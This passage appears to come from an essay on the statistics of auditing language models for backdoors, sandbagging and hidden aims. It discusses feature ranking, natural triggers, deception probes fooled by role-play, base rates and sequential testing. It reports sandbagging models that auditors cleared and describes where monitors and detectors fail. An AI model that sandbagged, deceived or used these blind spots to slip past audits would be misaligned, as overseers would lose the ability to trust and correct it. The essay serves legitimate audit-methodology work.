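Wu and Che ranked features by how much more active they were on transcripts about a planted objective, such as promoting a fictional dessert, than on control transcripts. They report that the top six were 5.2 to 21.8 times as active on the transcripts about the objective. They don't mention calculating these ratios on transcripts other than those used for the ranking, so the ratios are probably too high.

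The ratios are also weak evidence, as the paper's own comparison shows. On average, an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked the planted feature 12th and a crosscoder ranked it 9th. Yet the top six features had ratios of 4.9 to 18.8 for the autoencoder and 7.9 to 23.9 for the crosscoder. Picking the six features with the largest contrast will produce high ratios whether or not the planted feature is among them.

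The planted feature ranked first in all six runs, which is much better evidence, since this is very unlikely to happen by chance among 4,096 features. But Wu and Che knew the objective when they prepared the prompts, and a real auditor wouldn't know to ask about desserts. A clean model would also have some top-ranked feature on the same transcripts.

Wu and Che were more careful with a finding about how the Qwen model frames political topics. They chose which direction in the activations to suppress before they scored its effect, so they couldn't have adjusted the direction to fit the results. Suppressing it lowered the share of refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and the share of answers with a law-and-order framing on another set from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 unrelated prompts hardly changed.

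Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, preregistered part of their study, recording their criteria before seeing the results. Their method trains a suspect model on blatant examples of some behaviour while updating only a small fraction of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form tends to learn it faster than one that doesn't.

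Thirteen AuditBench models were candidates for the test, and each had to meet two conditions to be included. The model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than 50% of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower confidence limit on its lead over the ordinary Qwen model had to be above 20 percentage points. Seven models met both conditions, and the method distinguished all seven from ordinary Qwen.

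The criteria prevented the researchers from dropping a model because the method had failed on it, but did not fix the rule an auditor would use to flag a suspect. Kane and colleagues tried seven fractions of the parameters, from 0.5% to 100%, and saw the clearest separation at 10–20%. In an earlier experiment, the best range was 3–10% for most behaviours and 10–50% for another. An auditor who tries every fraction and reports the widest gap would have to run the same seven trials on clean fine-tunes to learn how wide a gap they produce. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the method's false-positive or false-negative rates.

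### Telling the reviewer what to expect

When an AI investigator judges the evidence, the wording of its instructions is another choice, and it can matter more than the choice of layer. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) asked language models to review backtests, which are trials of a trading strategy on past prices. They wrote 48 pairs of backtests, and the two in each pair differed in one detail of method, such as a line that lets the strategy use future prices. The table shows how one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did on the versions written as code.

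| Instructions | Flawed backtests caught | Clean backtests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Look for flaws | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| Look for flaws from a list of eight kinds | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| The same list, with a note that clean backtests are common | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The open-ended instructions made the model more suspicious but no better at finding flaws. In many of its false alarms, it cited a line that a careful researcher would have added as a safeguard.

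The note didn't work for every model. With it, GPT-4o mini also caught all 48 flawed backtests but wrongly flagged 38 of the 48 clean ones. The assigned role mattered too. With the note, DeepSeek flagged no clean backtests when acting as an auditor, five as a sceptical reviewer and six as a risk manager. The models' stated confidence didn't help much either, since 35% of their most confident verdicts on clean backtests were false alarms.

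The backtests were synthetic and half of them were clean, so the note was true. Even 0 of 48 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 6%. These rates won't carry over to audits of AI models, but the size of the change is a warning that a false-alarm rate measured with neutral instructions doesn't apply to an investigator who hears that the suspect has already failed another test.

Expectations may also influence analysts' choices. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* compared 38 analyses of the same data from another kind of brain imaging, and found less agreement on hypotheses with weak or inconsistent support in earlier research. Well-supported effects may be easier to detect. Some analysts may also have kept adjusting their methods until they got the answer they expected.

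### Freezing, splitting and hiding the suspect

The most direct remedy is to freeze the pipeline. Before examining the suspect model, the auditor writes down the layer, prompts, test statistic, threshold, any instructions for an AI investigator, and the grounds for excluding a reference model. A frozen pipeline can include a large search, as long as a program can run it the same way on every model.

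Opoku and Banahene (2026) worked this way in *CleanScore*, which tested whether models do better on the published wording of benchmark questions than on rewrites. They registered the audit in advance, reported their departures from the plan, and listed which choices they had made before seeing each result. Their registered rule for claiming contamination flagged a planted advantage of ten percentage points in only 5–11% of audits. The rule was this insensitive because it was cautious, not because it was registered, but registering it meant they couldn't quietly replace it with a more sensitive one.

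Splitting the data lets the auditor look for patterns in one part and test them on the other. *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* searched one half of its brain scans, preregistered the findings, and tested them on the other half. A link between social ideology and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, appeared in the first half but not in the second.

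Auditors can split their data by model as well as by prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for tuning the audit tools. Their results for two of the behaviours involved cover 64 runs, 16 on each of four models, so the published success rates seem to include models used for tuning.

Splitting the data leaves fewer clean models for the ranking. If an auditor has 39 clean models and uses 20 for exploration, 19 remain, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.025 to 0.05. Nichols objected to doing every brain study twice because "life is too short and research budgets too limited". He thought researchers should decide whether they want to locate an effect or measure its size.

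A third remedy is to hide which model is the suspect. A colleague mixes it with 19 clean decoys under random names, as in a blinded check of the false-alarm rate. The analyst can then change layers, invent a new statistic or follow a hunch before naming the most anomalous of the 20. If the suspect is clean and exchangeable with the decoys, the analyst will name it one time in 20, regardless of the choices made during the analysis.

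Hiding the models' names throughout the analysis takes a lot of labour. The blue team in the sandbagging game spent up to 160 person-hours on five models, and at that pace 20 models would take up to 640. The same analyst also can't repeat the analysis after learning the names. Hiding the names only while the analyst chooses the layer or the statistic takes less work. The analyst then treats all 20 models alike when making that choice, so the ranking that follows is still valid.

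### Room to explore

A drawback of strict rules is that an auditor can't preregister a search for something nobody has imagined. Wu and Che had no planted answer to look for when they found the political features in Qwen. An auditor who had tested only a fixed list of hypotheses might have missed them.

Auditors should be free to explore for as long as they like, but they have to stop before they calculate an error rate or effect size that they want others to rely on. If they used some data to choose the feature, layer or threshold, they can't use the same data for that calculation as though they had chosen beforehand, unless they put every clean model through the same search.

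Auditors can easily let the data shape their analysis without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they no longer know which came first. A dated copy of the frozen pipeline shows the order. An auditor without one should call the finding a lead and leave out the p-value.

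## From an anomaly to a backdoor or a misaligned aim

Suppose an auditor has frozen the pipeline, ranked a suspect model against 19 comparable clean ones, and found that the suspect scores highest, with a p-value of 0.05. The audit report concludes that the model has a backdoor or a hidden aim. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The suspect's score is extreme.
2. Clean models rarely score this high.
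3. Only a backdoor or a hidden aim would produce such a score.
4. Therefore the suspect has one.

A valid p-value supports only the first two statements, because it is calculated without any backdoored or misaligned models. The third needs evidence about everything else that could raise the score, such as an unusual training recipe or a weakness from ordinary training. Many published detectors lack support even for the second. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that the reported tests of almost all proposed defences use only backdoored models.

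### Triggers that nobody planted

Natural trojans are the clearest challenge to the third premise, because an auditor can recover a working trigger from a model that nobody tampered with. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes one in an ordinary image classifier from the internet. A 25-by-25-pixel patch showing the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made the classifier mistake 78% of hummingbird pictures for juncos.

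Natural triggers caused many false alarms in TrojAI, the US research programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote. In each round, teams received a mixture of clean and poisoned models and had to tell them apart. The second round used classifiers of synthetic traffic signs, and Liu and colleagues reported that up to 40% of its 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. One clean model had to distinguish two blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. When a scanner called ABS searched for a patch that would make the model mistake one sign for the other, it found one that resembled the symbol.

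ABS classifies a model as poisoned if it finds a small enough trigger, but the planted polygon triggers in that round covered anywhere from 85 to 3,200 pixels. With the size limit set at 3,200 pixels to include the largest triggers, ABS could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models. Liu and colleagues wrote a program to filter out these false alarms. It finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes, then the smallest set that distinguishes images with the trigger from images without it. If the sets largely overlap, the program classifies the trigger as natural. This check removed 78–100% of ABS's false alarms, but it increased the share of planted backdoors missed by up to 30%.

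*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural triggers in 56 normally trained models from the internet, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one classifier assign 94% of 50,000 test images to a single class. In a model that classified film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the verdict on 90% of the test reviews it was meant to flip. Scanners built for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 triggers. An auditor who uses such a scanner will therefore see fewer false alarms than the number of natural triggers suggests, but a broader search will produce many more.

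The final TrojAI report gives lower figures. For each of the first 12 rounds, Reese and colleagues counted the clean models that at least half the teams' best detectors misjudged. These made up between 1% and 14% of the clean models in the test sets, with 2 of 72 in the second round. The 40% came from a different set of models and counted triggers rather than verdicts, so the results don't conflict. The lower figures also leave out mistakes made by fewer than half the detectors, so a single detector could have had a much higher false-alarm rate.

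The commonly misjudged models had often received stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In the fifth round, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. The detectors may have reacted to these differences in training rather than to triggers. Reese and colleagues say further work is needed to establish whether the models contained any triggers.

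In a separate experiment, the researchers searched for triggers directly. They used traffic-sign models from the eleventh round and optimised small patches that resembled the planted triggers in size and position. Some of the patches on poisoned models reproduced the planted trigger. With those excluded, clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable, and none of the remaining small patches on the signs worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

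The strength of a trigger is therefore a useful clue to whether it was planted, but not proof. The patch that worked on 94% of images shows that a natural trigger can be small and strong when the search has fewer restrictions than the one for traffic-sign patches. Those patches had to keep working through simulated rain and fog, and many of the traffic-sign models had training that made them harder to fool.

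There is hardly any evidence for language models. The TrojAI report's chapter on natural trojans in language models examines only models with planted backdoors, plus one clean model for comparison. In two poisoned versions of Gemma 2, the trigger word received more attention (a measure of how much one token influences the processing of others) than it did in the clean version, based on five prompts per trigger. The experiment doesn't estimate how many clean language models have triggers or how often a detector would flag them.

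Ranking against clean models controls the false-alarm rate however common natural trojans are, but their frequency affects what a flag means. If 40% of clean models have a strong natural trigger, 19 references will almost certainly include several. A planted trigger must be stronger than all of them to rank first, so the test loses power. If only 2% have one, there is a 68% chance that none of the 19 references does. A clean suspect with a natural trigger would then probably rank first, and the auditor would recover a working trigger.

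### Three claims behind one flag

That auditor would be right to say that the model has an exploitable trigger but wrong to say that someone tampered with it. Audit reports often treat these two statements and a third, about the model's aims, as one claim, although each can be true without the others.

| Claim | A case where only this claim is true | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an exploitable trigger | The film-review model that "tomatoes" fools | Trying the trigger on fresh inputs and counting how often it works |
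| Someone tampered with the model | An attempted poisoning that had no effect | Poisoned training examples, altered files, access records |
| The model pursues a hidden aim | An aim that arose during ordinary training on rewards | Behaviour that serves the aim in varied situations |

The claims also require different responses. A company that learns its model has an exploitable trigger can restrict the model's use or retrain it. Tao and colleagues removed the weaknesses they studied by retraining, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. A company that learns of tampering has to investigate its supplier or its own staff. Liu and colleagues argue that nobody should blame a model's makers for natural triggers, which are unavoidable when two classes look alike. An auditor who has shown only that a trigger exists has no grounds to accuse anyone of tampering.

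A planted trigger doesn't establish a hidden aim either. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss models that researchers trained to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Such a model may be showing a conditioned reflex, much as an opossum plays dead when threatened. A poker player's bluff is more complex because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues reserve the term "strategic deception" for behaviour like the bluff, and they think it is often hard to tell which kind of behaviour a language model is showing.

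### Reverse inference

Neuroscientists call the error in the third premise reverse inference, a term Russell Poldrack used in 2006 when he examined this common pattern of argument. For example, a researcher finds that a brain region is active in a new study, knows that earlier studies found it active when people felt disgust, and concludes that the new volunteers must have felt disgust. The argument fails if many other processes activate the same region. The insula, for instance, responds to disgust, but also to pain and many other tasks.

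How much the activity says about the process depends on a likelihood ratio. For an audit, the ratio is

LR = P(flag | the model has a hidden aim) / P(flag | it has none).

If a brain region is active in 60% of tasks that involve disgust and 30% of tasks that don't, its activity has a likelihood ratio of 2. That is weak evidence of disgust, even if the p-value for the activity itself is one in a million. In an audit, the numerator of this ratio is the test's power, and the denominator is its false-alarm rate, which has to account for every kind of harmless model that the flagged model might be. The rarer hidden aims are among audited models, the larger the ratio must be.

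An auditor can easily overestimate the ratio of a probe's detection rate to its false-alarm rate by mixing rates for runs with rates for turns. With its threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the deception probe in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification. Dividing 56.8 by 2 gives 28, but the detection rate is for runs and the false-alarm rate is for turns. Suppose a run has ten turns and one alarm is enough to flag it. If the turns are independent, the probe would flag 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, of neutral runs, and the ratio would drop to about 3. At the probe's stricter threshold of 1%, the ratio would be about 2.

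Neutral turns are also an easy comparison, because the probe may be more likely to flag harmless runs about lying, such as writing a crime novel. If it flagged 40% of those runs, the ratio for distinguishing them from falsification would be 56.8/40, or 1.4. An auditor who can't rule out fiction as the explanation for a flag has to use this ratio, not the one for neutral runs.

Role-play exposes the problem in published probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer factual questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. They tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses, half of them correct answers from the ordinary assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated true from false answers well, with an AUROC between 0.86 and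 0.94.

In that test, however, every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true one followed a prompt for a helpful assistant, so a probe could do well just by recognising the prompt. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the scores fell below chance. One honesty probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the score of a probe that relies on asking the model whether it lied fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

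Another test explains part of the failure. The researchers gave the model a sum and told it to put the answer in square brackets, then compared the probes' scores for a wrong answer in square brackets and a correct one in round brackets. All but one of the published probes rated the wrong answer as more truthful, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The exception was a probe whose scores tend to be inverted. The probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which usually accompanies dishonesty in their training data. An auditor using one of them could accuse a model of deception because it had ignored a formatting rule.

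von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples in which the model had instructions to answer wrongly, so that obedience and truth pointed in opposite directions. It scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt and a perfect 1 on the bracket test. Careful training data can clearly help, but nobody has a complete list of the things a probe might confuse with lying. On Gemma 4, the probe that asks the model whether it lied did almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar ones, yet scored 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

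Deception probes may not have a single property to detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and concluded that they respond to distinct properties of a text. Choosing the best single probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound, because the researchers matched the probes after seeing the results.

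Labels on sparse autoencoder features are no more reliable. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), researchers monitored Gemma Scope features while language models lied in a hidden-role game. Features automatically labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature about secrecy responded reliably. This lowers the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a high score when the model is lying. If a feature rarely responds to lies but often responds to stories about betrayal, a high score is evidence against lying.

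People make the same mistake without any probe. In the sandbagging game, the auditors gave a 95% probability that one benign model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues reveal that it was a copy of the auditors' own trusted reference model, with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors suspected it because it kept repeating failed commands, which they didn't expect from a model of its apparent size. They probably exaggerated the 95%, since the rules rewarded confidence. An AI agent that read another benign model's transcripts found the model's 49.9% accuracy suspiciously close to half, and suggested that the model had chosen that score to avoid attention.

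### Evidence for the third premise

The most useful controls are harmless changes of about the same size as the suspected one. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment with two question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". They trained sparse autoencoders on both models and compared which features were active in texts with and without the trigger. In several layers, the trigger changed the set of active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one, as expected if the autoencoder had captured the backdoor. But "talkative", a harmless word that is about as common, produced a similar difference, so they could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor.

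For whole models, the equivalent is a second set of reference models with harmless additions, such as a fixed greeting, a house style or the vocabulary of one industry. If the suspect model outscores 19 of these as well, the auditor can reject the more relevant null hypothesis that somebody made a harmless change. This still rules out only the kinds of change the auditor included.

Testing models with known planted aims or backdoors gives an estimate of the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the pipeline flags such models. Suppose the frozen pipeline flags 30 of 50 backdoored models (60%), 5% of ordinary clean models, and 6 of 40 models with harmless additions (15%). The ratio is 12 against ordinary clean models but only 4 against models with harmless additions. The second figure is the better guide if the supplier is known to customise its models.

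This calculation is difficult for hidden aims because, Smith and colleagues argue, researchers don't yet have enough cases that they can confidently label as strategic deception. They describe a test in which the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, including "I snap to attention", and then assured the president that all was well. This would count as a lie in the test, but they doubt that the model believed it was deceiving anyone. In other cases, a prompt may change what the model believes, so that a false answer is sincere.

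The model's written reasoning offers a partial solution. If a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, the label is clear, and Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. But a detector validated this way may have learned to recognise only deception that a model puts into words. Models with planted aims can provide more examples, though Smith and colleagues point out that their beliefs and intentions are just as hard to establish. A likelihood ratio estimated from planted aims also might not apply to aims that arise during ordinary training.

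Confirming the behaviour gives better evidence than any of these ratios. An auditor who has a candidate trigger can add it to fresh inputs, add control phrases of the same length and style to the same inputs, and compare the results. If the candidate reliably causes harmful behaviour and the controls don't, that establishes the first of the three claims, and the original p-value hardly matters. To show tampering, the auditor still needs evidence from the model's history, such as training examples that pair the phrase with the harmful behaviour.

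Showing that a model has a misaligned aim takes more experiments. Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model has been led to believe across closely related situations, and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If a model hides a mistake only when it has reason to think its supervisor hasn't noticed, the behaviour is less likely to be a reflex. The auditor should also try telling the model to stop role-playing. When Smith and colleagues did this after prompts like the one about the secret service agent, Gemini almost always dropped the character.

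### When the audit raises no alarm

A high p-value means only that the suspect model looked ordinary on one statistic, and it may still have a backdoor. How reassuring it is to get no alarm depends on another likelihood ratio, the chance of no alarm with a backdoor divided by the chance of no alarm without one. For an audit with a power of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. An auditor who initially put the chance of a backdoor at 50% should still put it at about 30%. If the power is also only 5%, the ratio is 1 and the audit has provided no information.

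Power also varies with the kind of backdoor. In one TrojAI round, four detectors perfectly separated clean language models from models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues report that when the test team tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Weak triggers aren't always much harder to find. In an earlier round with question-answering models, the typical loss of AUROC was under 0.05. Weak triggers can still be dangerous, since an attacker whose trigger works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

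Pichler and colleagues prove that no audit can have useful power against every possible backdoor. In their setting, an attacker may have replaced part of a model's training data, and a detector tests whether this happened. They average the detector's false-alarm and miss rates, so a coin toss scores 50%. If the number of possible training examples is unlimited, every detector designed without knowledge of the attacker does no better than a coin toss on some combination of clean data and attack, even if it is given all the training data and the exact distribution of clean data.

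A simple case shows why a universal backdoor detector can fail. Suppose clean examples come at random from an enormous collection, and the attacker's examples come from a secret thousandth of it. Each poisoned example looks ordinary, so the only sign the detector can use is that examples repeat slightly more often than they should. In a collection that large, there will be no repeats. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a universal detector with an error of 10% would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples, whereas the actual dataset has 60,000 images.

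The theorem concerns the worst case, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can succeed against specific kinds of attack. Their definition also counts any replacement of data as a backdoor, even if it doesn't change what the model does, so some of the undetectable cases may be harmless. In practice, every detector relies on assumptions about the attacker, and a negative result is informative only where those assumptions hold. Someone who knows which statistic an audit uses may also be able to suppress it.

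The sandbagging game shows what can happen when auditors clear a model because they found nothing suspicious. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that they were confident only one of the five models should be deployed, but that model was one of the two sandbaggers. They had found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Their deception probes gave it high scores across many tests, but they didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

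When an audit finds nothing, the auditor can report this honestly by stating what the audit would probably have detected. For example, the auditor could write that the procedure detected 45 of 50 planted triggers of up to five tokens that worked at least 95% of the time, that it found none in this model, and that nobody has measured its power to detect weaker triggers or hidden aims. A company can then judge whether the audit could detect the backdoors it fears most.

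## Base rates, many models and repeated audits

The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on the audit's power, its false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of backdoored models among all those the auditor tests.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 models from a public repository, and 10 of them (1%) have backdoors. The audit has 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, so it flags 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. About 85% of its flags are therefore false, even though it flags only 5% of the clean models.

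Confusing the two numbers is the base-rate fallacy, a familiar problem in monitoring computer networks for attacks. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate limits such systems because attacks are rare. The same is true in the repository. Even if an audit with the same 5% false-alarm rate caught all ten backdoored models, only 17% of its flags would be correct.

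Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more. At 0.1%, the audit flags about one clean model, so 9 of its 10 flags are right. But a rank p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1) with n references, so a 0.1% threshold requires at least 999 references. An auditor who wants to be 95% sure that the true false-alarm rate is at most 0.1% for one particular set of references needs 2,995. A stricter threshold usually reduces power somewhat, but this matters less. At 50% power, about 83% of the flags would still be right.

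| Share of models with backdoors | Flags that are right, 5% false-alarm rate | 1% rate | 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| References needed | 19 | 99 | 999 |

The table assumes 90% power. An auditor rarely knows which row applies, and the number of flags is weak evidence. A repository with no backdoors would produce 50 flags on average and one with ten would produce about 59, but chance alone can easily shift the count by nine.

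The arithmetic also shows that a small set of clean models provides little evidence about screening. Khilar tested six, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 39%. At that rate, only about 2.5% of the flags in this repository would be right, even if the detector caught every backdoored model.

### Flagging models in a repository

The auditor can avoid guessing the base rate by applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the models' p-values, as with features. With 1,000 models and a permitted false discovery rate of 10%, flagging ten models requires p-values of 0.001 or less, which again requires 999 references. Flagging 100 models requires p-values of 0.01 or less, and so 99 references. Using a Bonferroni correction to limit the chance of any false flag to 5% would require 19,999 references.

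All these p-values come from the same references, so they aren't independent. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) describes this as comparing many cases with one control sample. If the references happen to score low, every suspect looks more anomalous.

Bates, Candès and colleagues show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the correlation between the p-values of two clean suspects is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.05 with 19 references. This is small, but it applies to every pair. If all 1,000 models are clean and the auditor flags those that outscore all 19 references, there will be 50 false alarms on average. The count would usually fall between 35 and 65 if the p-values were independent, but because the models share references, it exceeds 100 about 13.5% of the time and is below 10 about 17% of the time.

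Some statistical methods are not valid under this dependence. Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a whole batch is clean. Bates and colleagues calculate that its nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5% when there are three suspects for every reference and large numbers of both. For the tenth of auditors whose references happen to score lowest, the rate is at least about 72%.

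The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still works under the kind of positive dependence that Bates and colleagues prove these p-values have. Loosely, a high p-value for one clean model makes high p-values for the others more likely. Under this dependence, the false discovery rate is at most the permitted rate times the share of clean models. With a permitted rate of 10% and 99% clean models, the bound is 9.9%.

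The proof assumes that scores never tie and that clean suspects come from the same distribution as the references, independently of them and of one another. Models in public repositories can easily violate these assumptions. If someone uploads 40 near-copies of one odd but clean model, the audit may flag all 40.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of references. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. But with 1,000 references, one version of the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, so reaching 0.001 would take roughly 4,600 references.

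### Auditing every checkpoint

A developer may also audit the same model many times during training. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false alarm.

A company that repeats an audit on each new release will also eventually see a small regression by chance. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour, then in September reported a slight regression for Mythos 5.1. That regression may be real, but chance could also explain it.

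Audits of successive checkpoints aren't independent, because each checkpoint inherits most of its weights from the one before. A harmless quirk that raised the score in week 3 will probably still be there in week 4. In the extreme case, the model doesn't change between two audits, and the auditor ranks it against a new set of 19 references the second time. A clean model outscores one set with probability 1/20 and both sets with probability 1/39, so if it ranked first in the earlier audit, it has a 20/39 chance, or 51%, of ranking first again.

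Correlation between repeated audits concentrates false alarms in fewer training runs. Medical researchers have studied a similar case, in which they test a treatment repeatedly as patients join a trial. With 20 evenly spaced tests, the test statistics at the 10th and 20th have a correlation of 0.71, because the 10th test includes half the patients in the 20th. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance of at least one false positive when each test uses the 5% significance level.

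| Looks | Independent tests | Accumulating patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

With unlimited looks, both figures approach 100%. An auditor can't copy the last column directly, because the correlation between checkpoints depends on how much training changed the model between them. The problem of repeated looks is easy to overlook. In Pocock's survey of 40 cancer trials, researchers had checked interim results in 33, and of the 38 trials with an answer about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule.

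The standard remedy is alpha spending, in which researchers divide alpha, the total false-alarm probability they are willing to accept, among the looks. An auditor who plans 20 looks can allot 0.25% to each, which keeps the total at or below 5% however the checkpoints are correlated. With rank p-values, this requires at least 399 references.

Researchers don't have to divide the allowed error rate equally among looks or fix the number of looks. DeMets and Lan (1994) explain in *Interim Analysis* that researchers need only choose in advance a spending function, which sets how much of the error rate they may have used by the time they have a given fraction of the data. At each look, they calculate the threshold from the unused part and the correlation with earlier looks. Someone could abuse this by looking more often when a result is nearly significant. DeMets and Lan cite work showing that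 a determined abuser could double the error rate, but that the common spending functions limit the increase.

One popular choice, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, uses almost none of the allowed false-alarm probability at the first look. With five looks, a z-score has to exceed 4.56 at the first and 2.04 at the last. This suits a trial whose early results are unreliable, but it works badly for a rank test, which would need nearly 200,000 references to reach the first threshold's p-value of about 5 in a million.

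If the developer can repeat the whole training run, 19 clean runs are enough to keep the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%. The auditor scores each clean run at the same 20 checkpoints as the suspect and uses the highest score from any clean run as the threshold. The auditor can raise the alarm as soon as the suspect exceeds that threshold. A false alarm therefore requires the suspect's highest score to beat the highest scores of all 19 clean runs. This method uses the maximum statistic again, taken over checkpoints instead of features.

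### Betting against a clean model

Alpha spending still requires a plan for how much alpha to use and when, whereas e-values allow an auditor to stop or continue for any reason. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a non-negative test statistic with an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares it to the winnings of a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the null were true.

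In a fair game, the chance that a bettor's money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. An auditor who raises an alarm only when the money reaches that level therefore has a total false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

Suppose a supplier delivers a separately trained model each month, and the auditor ranks this suspect against 19 new reference models. Each month the auditor bets half of their current money that the suspect will rank first. A clean suspect ranks first one time in 20, so a fair bet pays 20 times the stake. A win multiplies the auditor's money by 0.5 + 0.5 × 20, or 10.5, and a loss halves it. If the suspects are clean, the average multiplier is (10.5 + 19 × 0.5)/20, which is 1.

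| Month | Suspect's rank among 20 | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 |
| 1 | 1st | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 5th | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 1st | 10.5 | 55.1 |

The money passes 20 in the third month, so the auditor can reject the hypothesis that all the supplier's models are clean. The flag applies to the supplier's models as a group and doesn't identify which one has the fault. The flexibility made the test somewhat less powerful. An ordinary rank test at the 5% level would have flagged the model in the first month.

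Multiplying the results of successive bets is valid only if each bet is fair given everything that happened before. Successive checkpoints don't meet this condition, because a model that ranked first and hasn't changed since will rank first again 51% of the time, and the average multiplier is then about 5.6 instead of 1. A supplier with an odd but harmless training recipe would cause the same problem from month to month.

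For checkpoints, the auditor can average e-values instead. Wang and Ramdas (2020) point out in *False discovery rate control with e-values* that an average of e-values is itself an e-value, even when they depend on one another. Suppose there are 20 planned checkpoints and 99 references, and the e-value at each checkpoint is 100 if the suspect ranks first and 0 otherwise. Each first place adds 5 to the average over all 20 checkpoints, so the fourth brings it to 20 and raises the alarm. This method needs about a quarter as many references as testing each checkpoint at a 0.25% false alarm rate, but it would miss a backdoor that appeared only in the last three checkpoints.

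Wang and Ramdas also adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their version controls the false discovery rate under any dependence, so it remains valid for the 40 near-copies in the repository. With 999 references, the auditor can give each model an e-value of 1,000 if it outscores all of them and 0 otherwise. At a permitted false discovery rate of 10%, if at least ten models outscore every reference, the auditor may flag them all. A model that outscores all but one reference gets an e-value of 0 and can't be flagged, whereas the ordinary procedure might have flagged it.

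*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to check whether a model's behaviour has changed since an earlier version. The test gives both versions the same prompts and scores the replies, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how the scores differ, then bets on the next batch. If the versions behave alike, there is no difference to learn and the bets don't gain on average.

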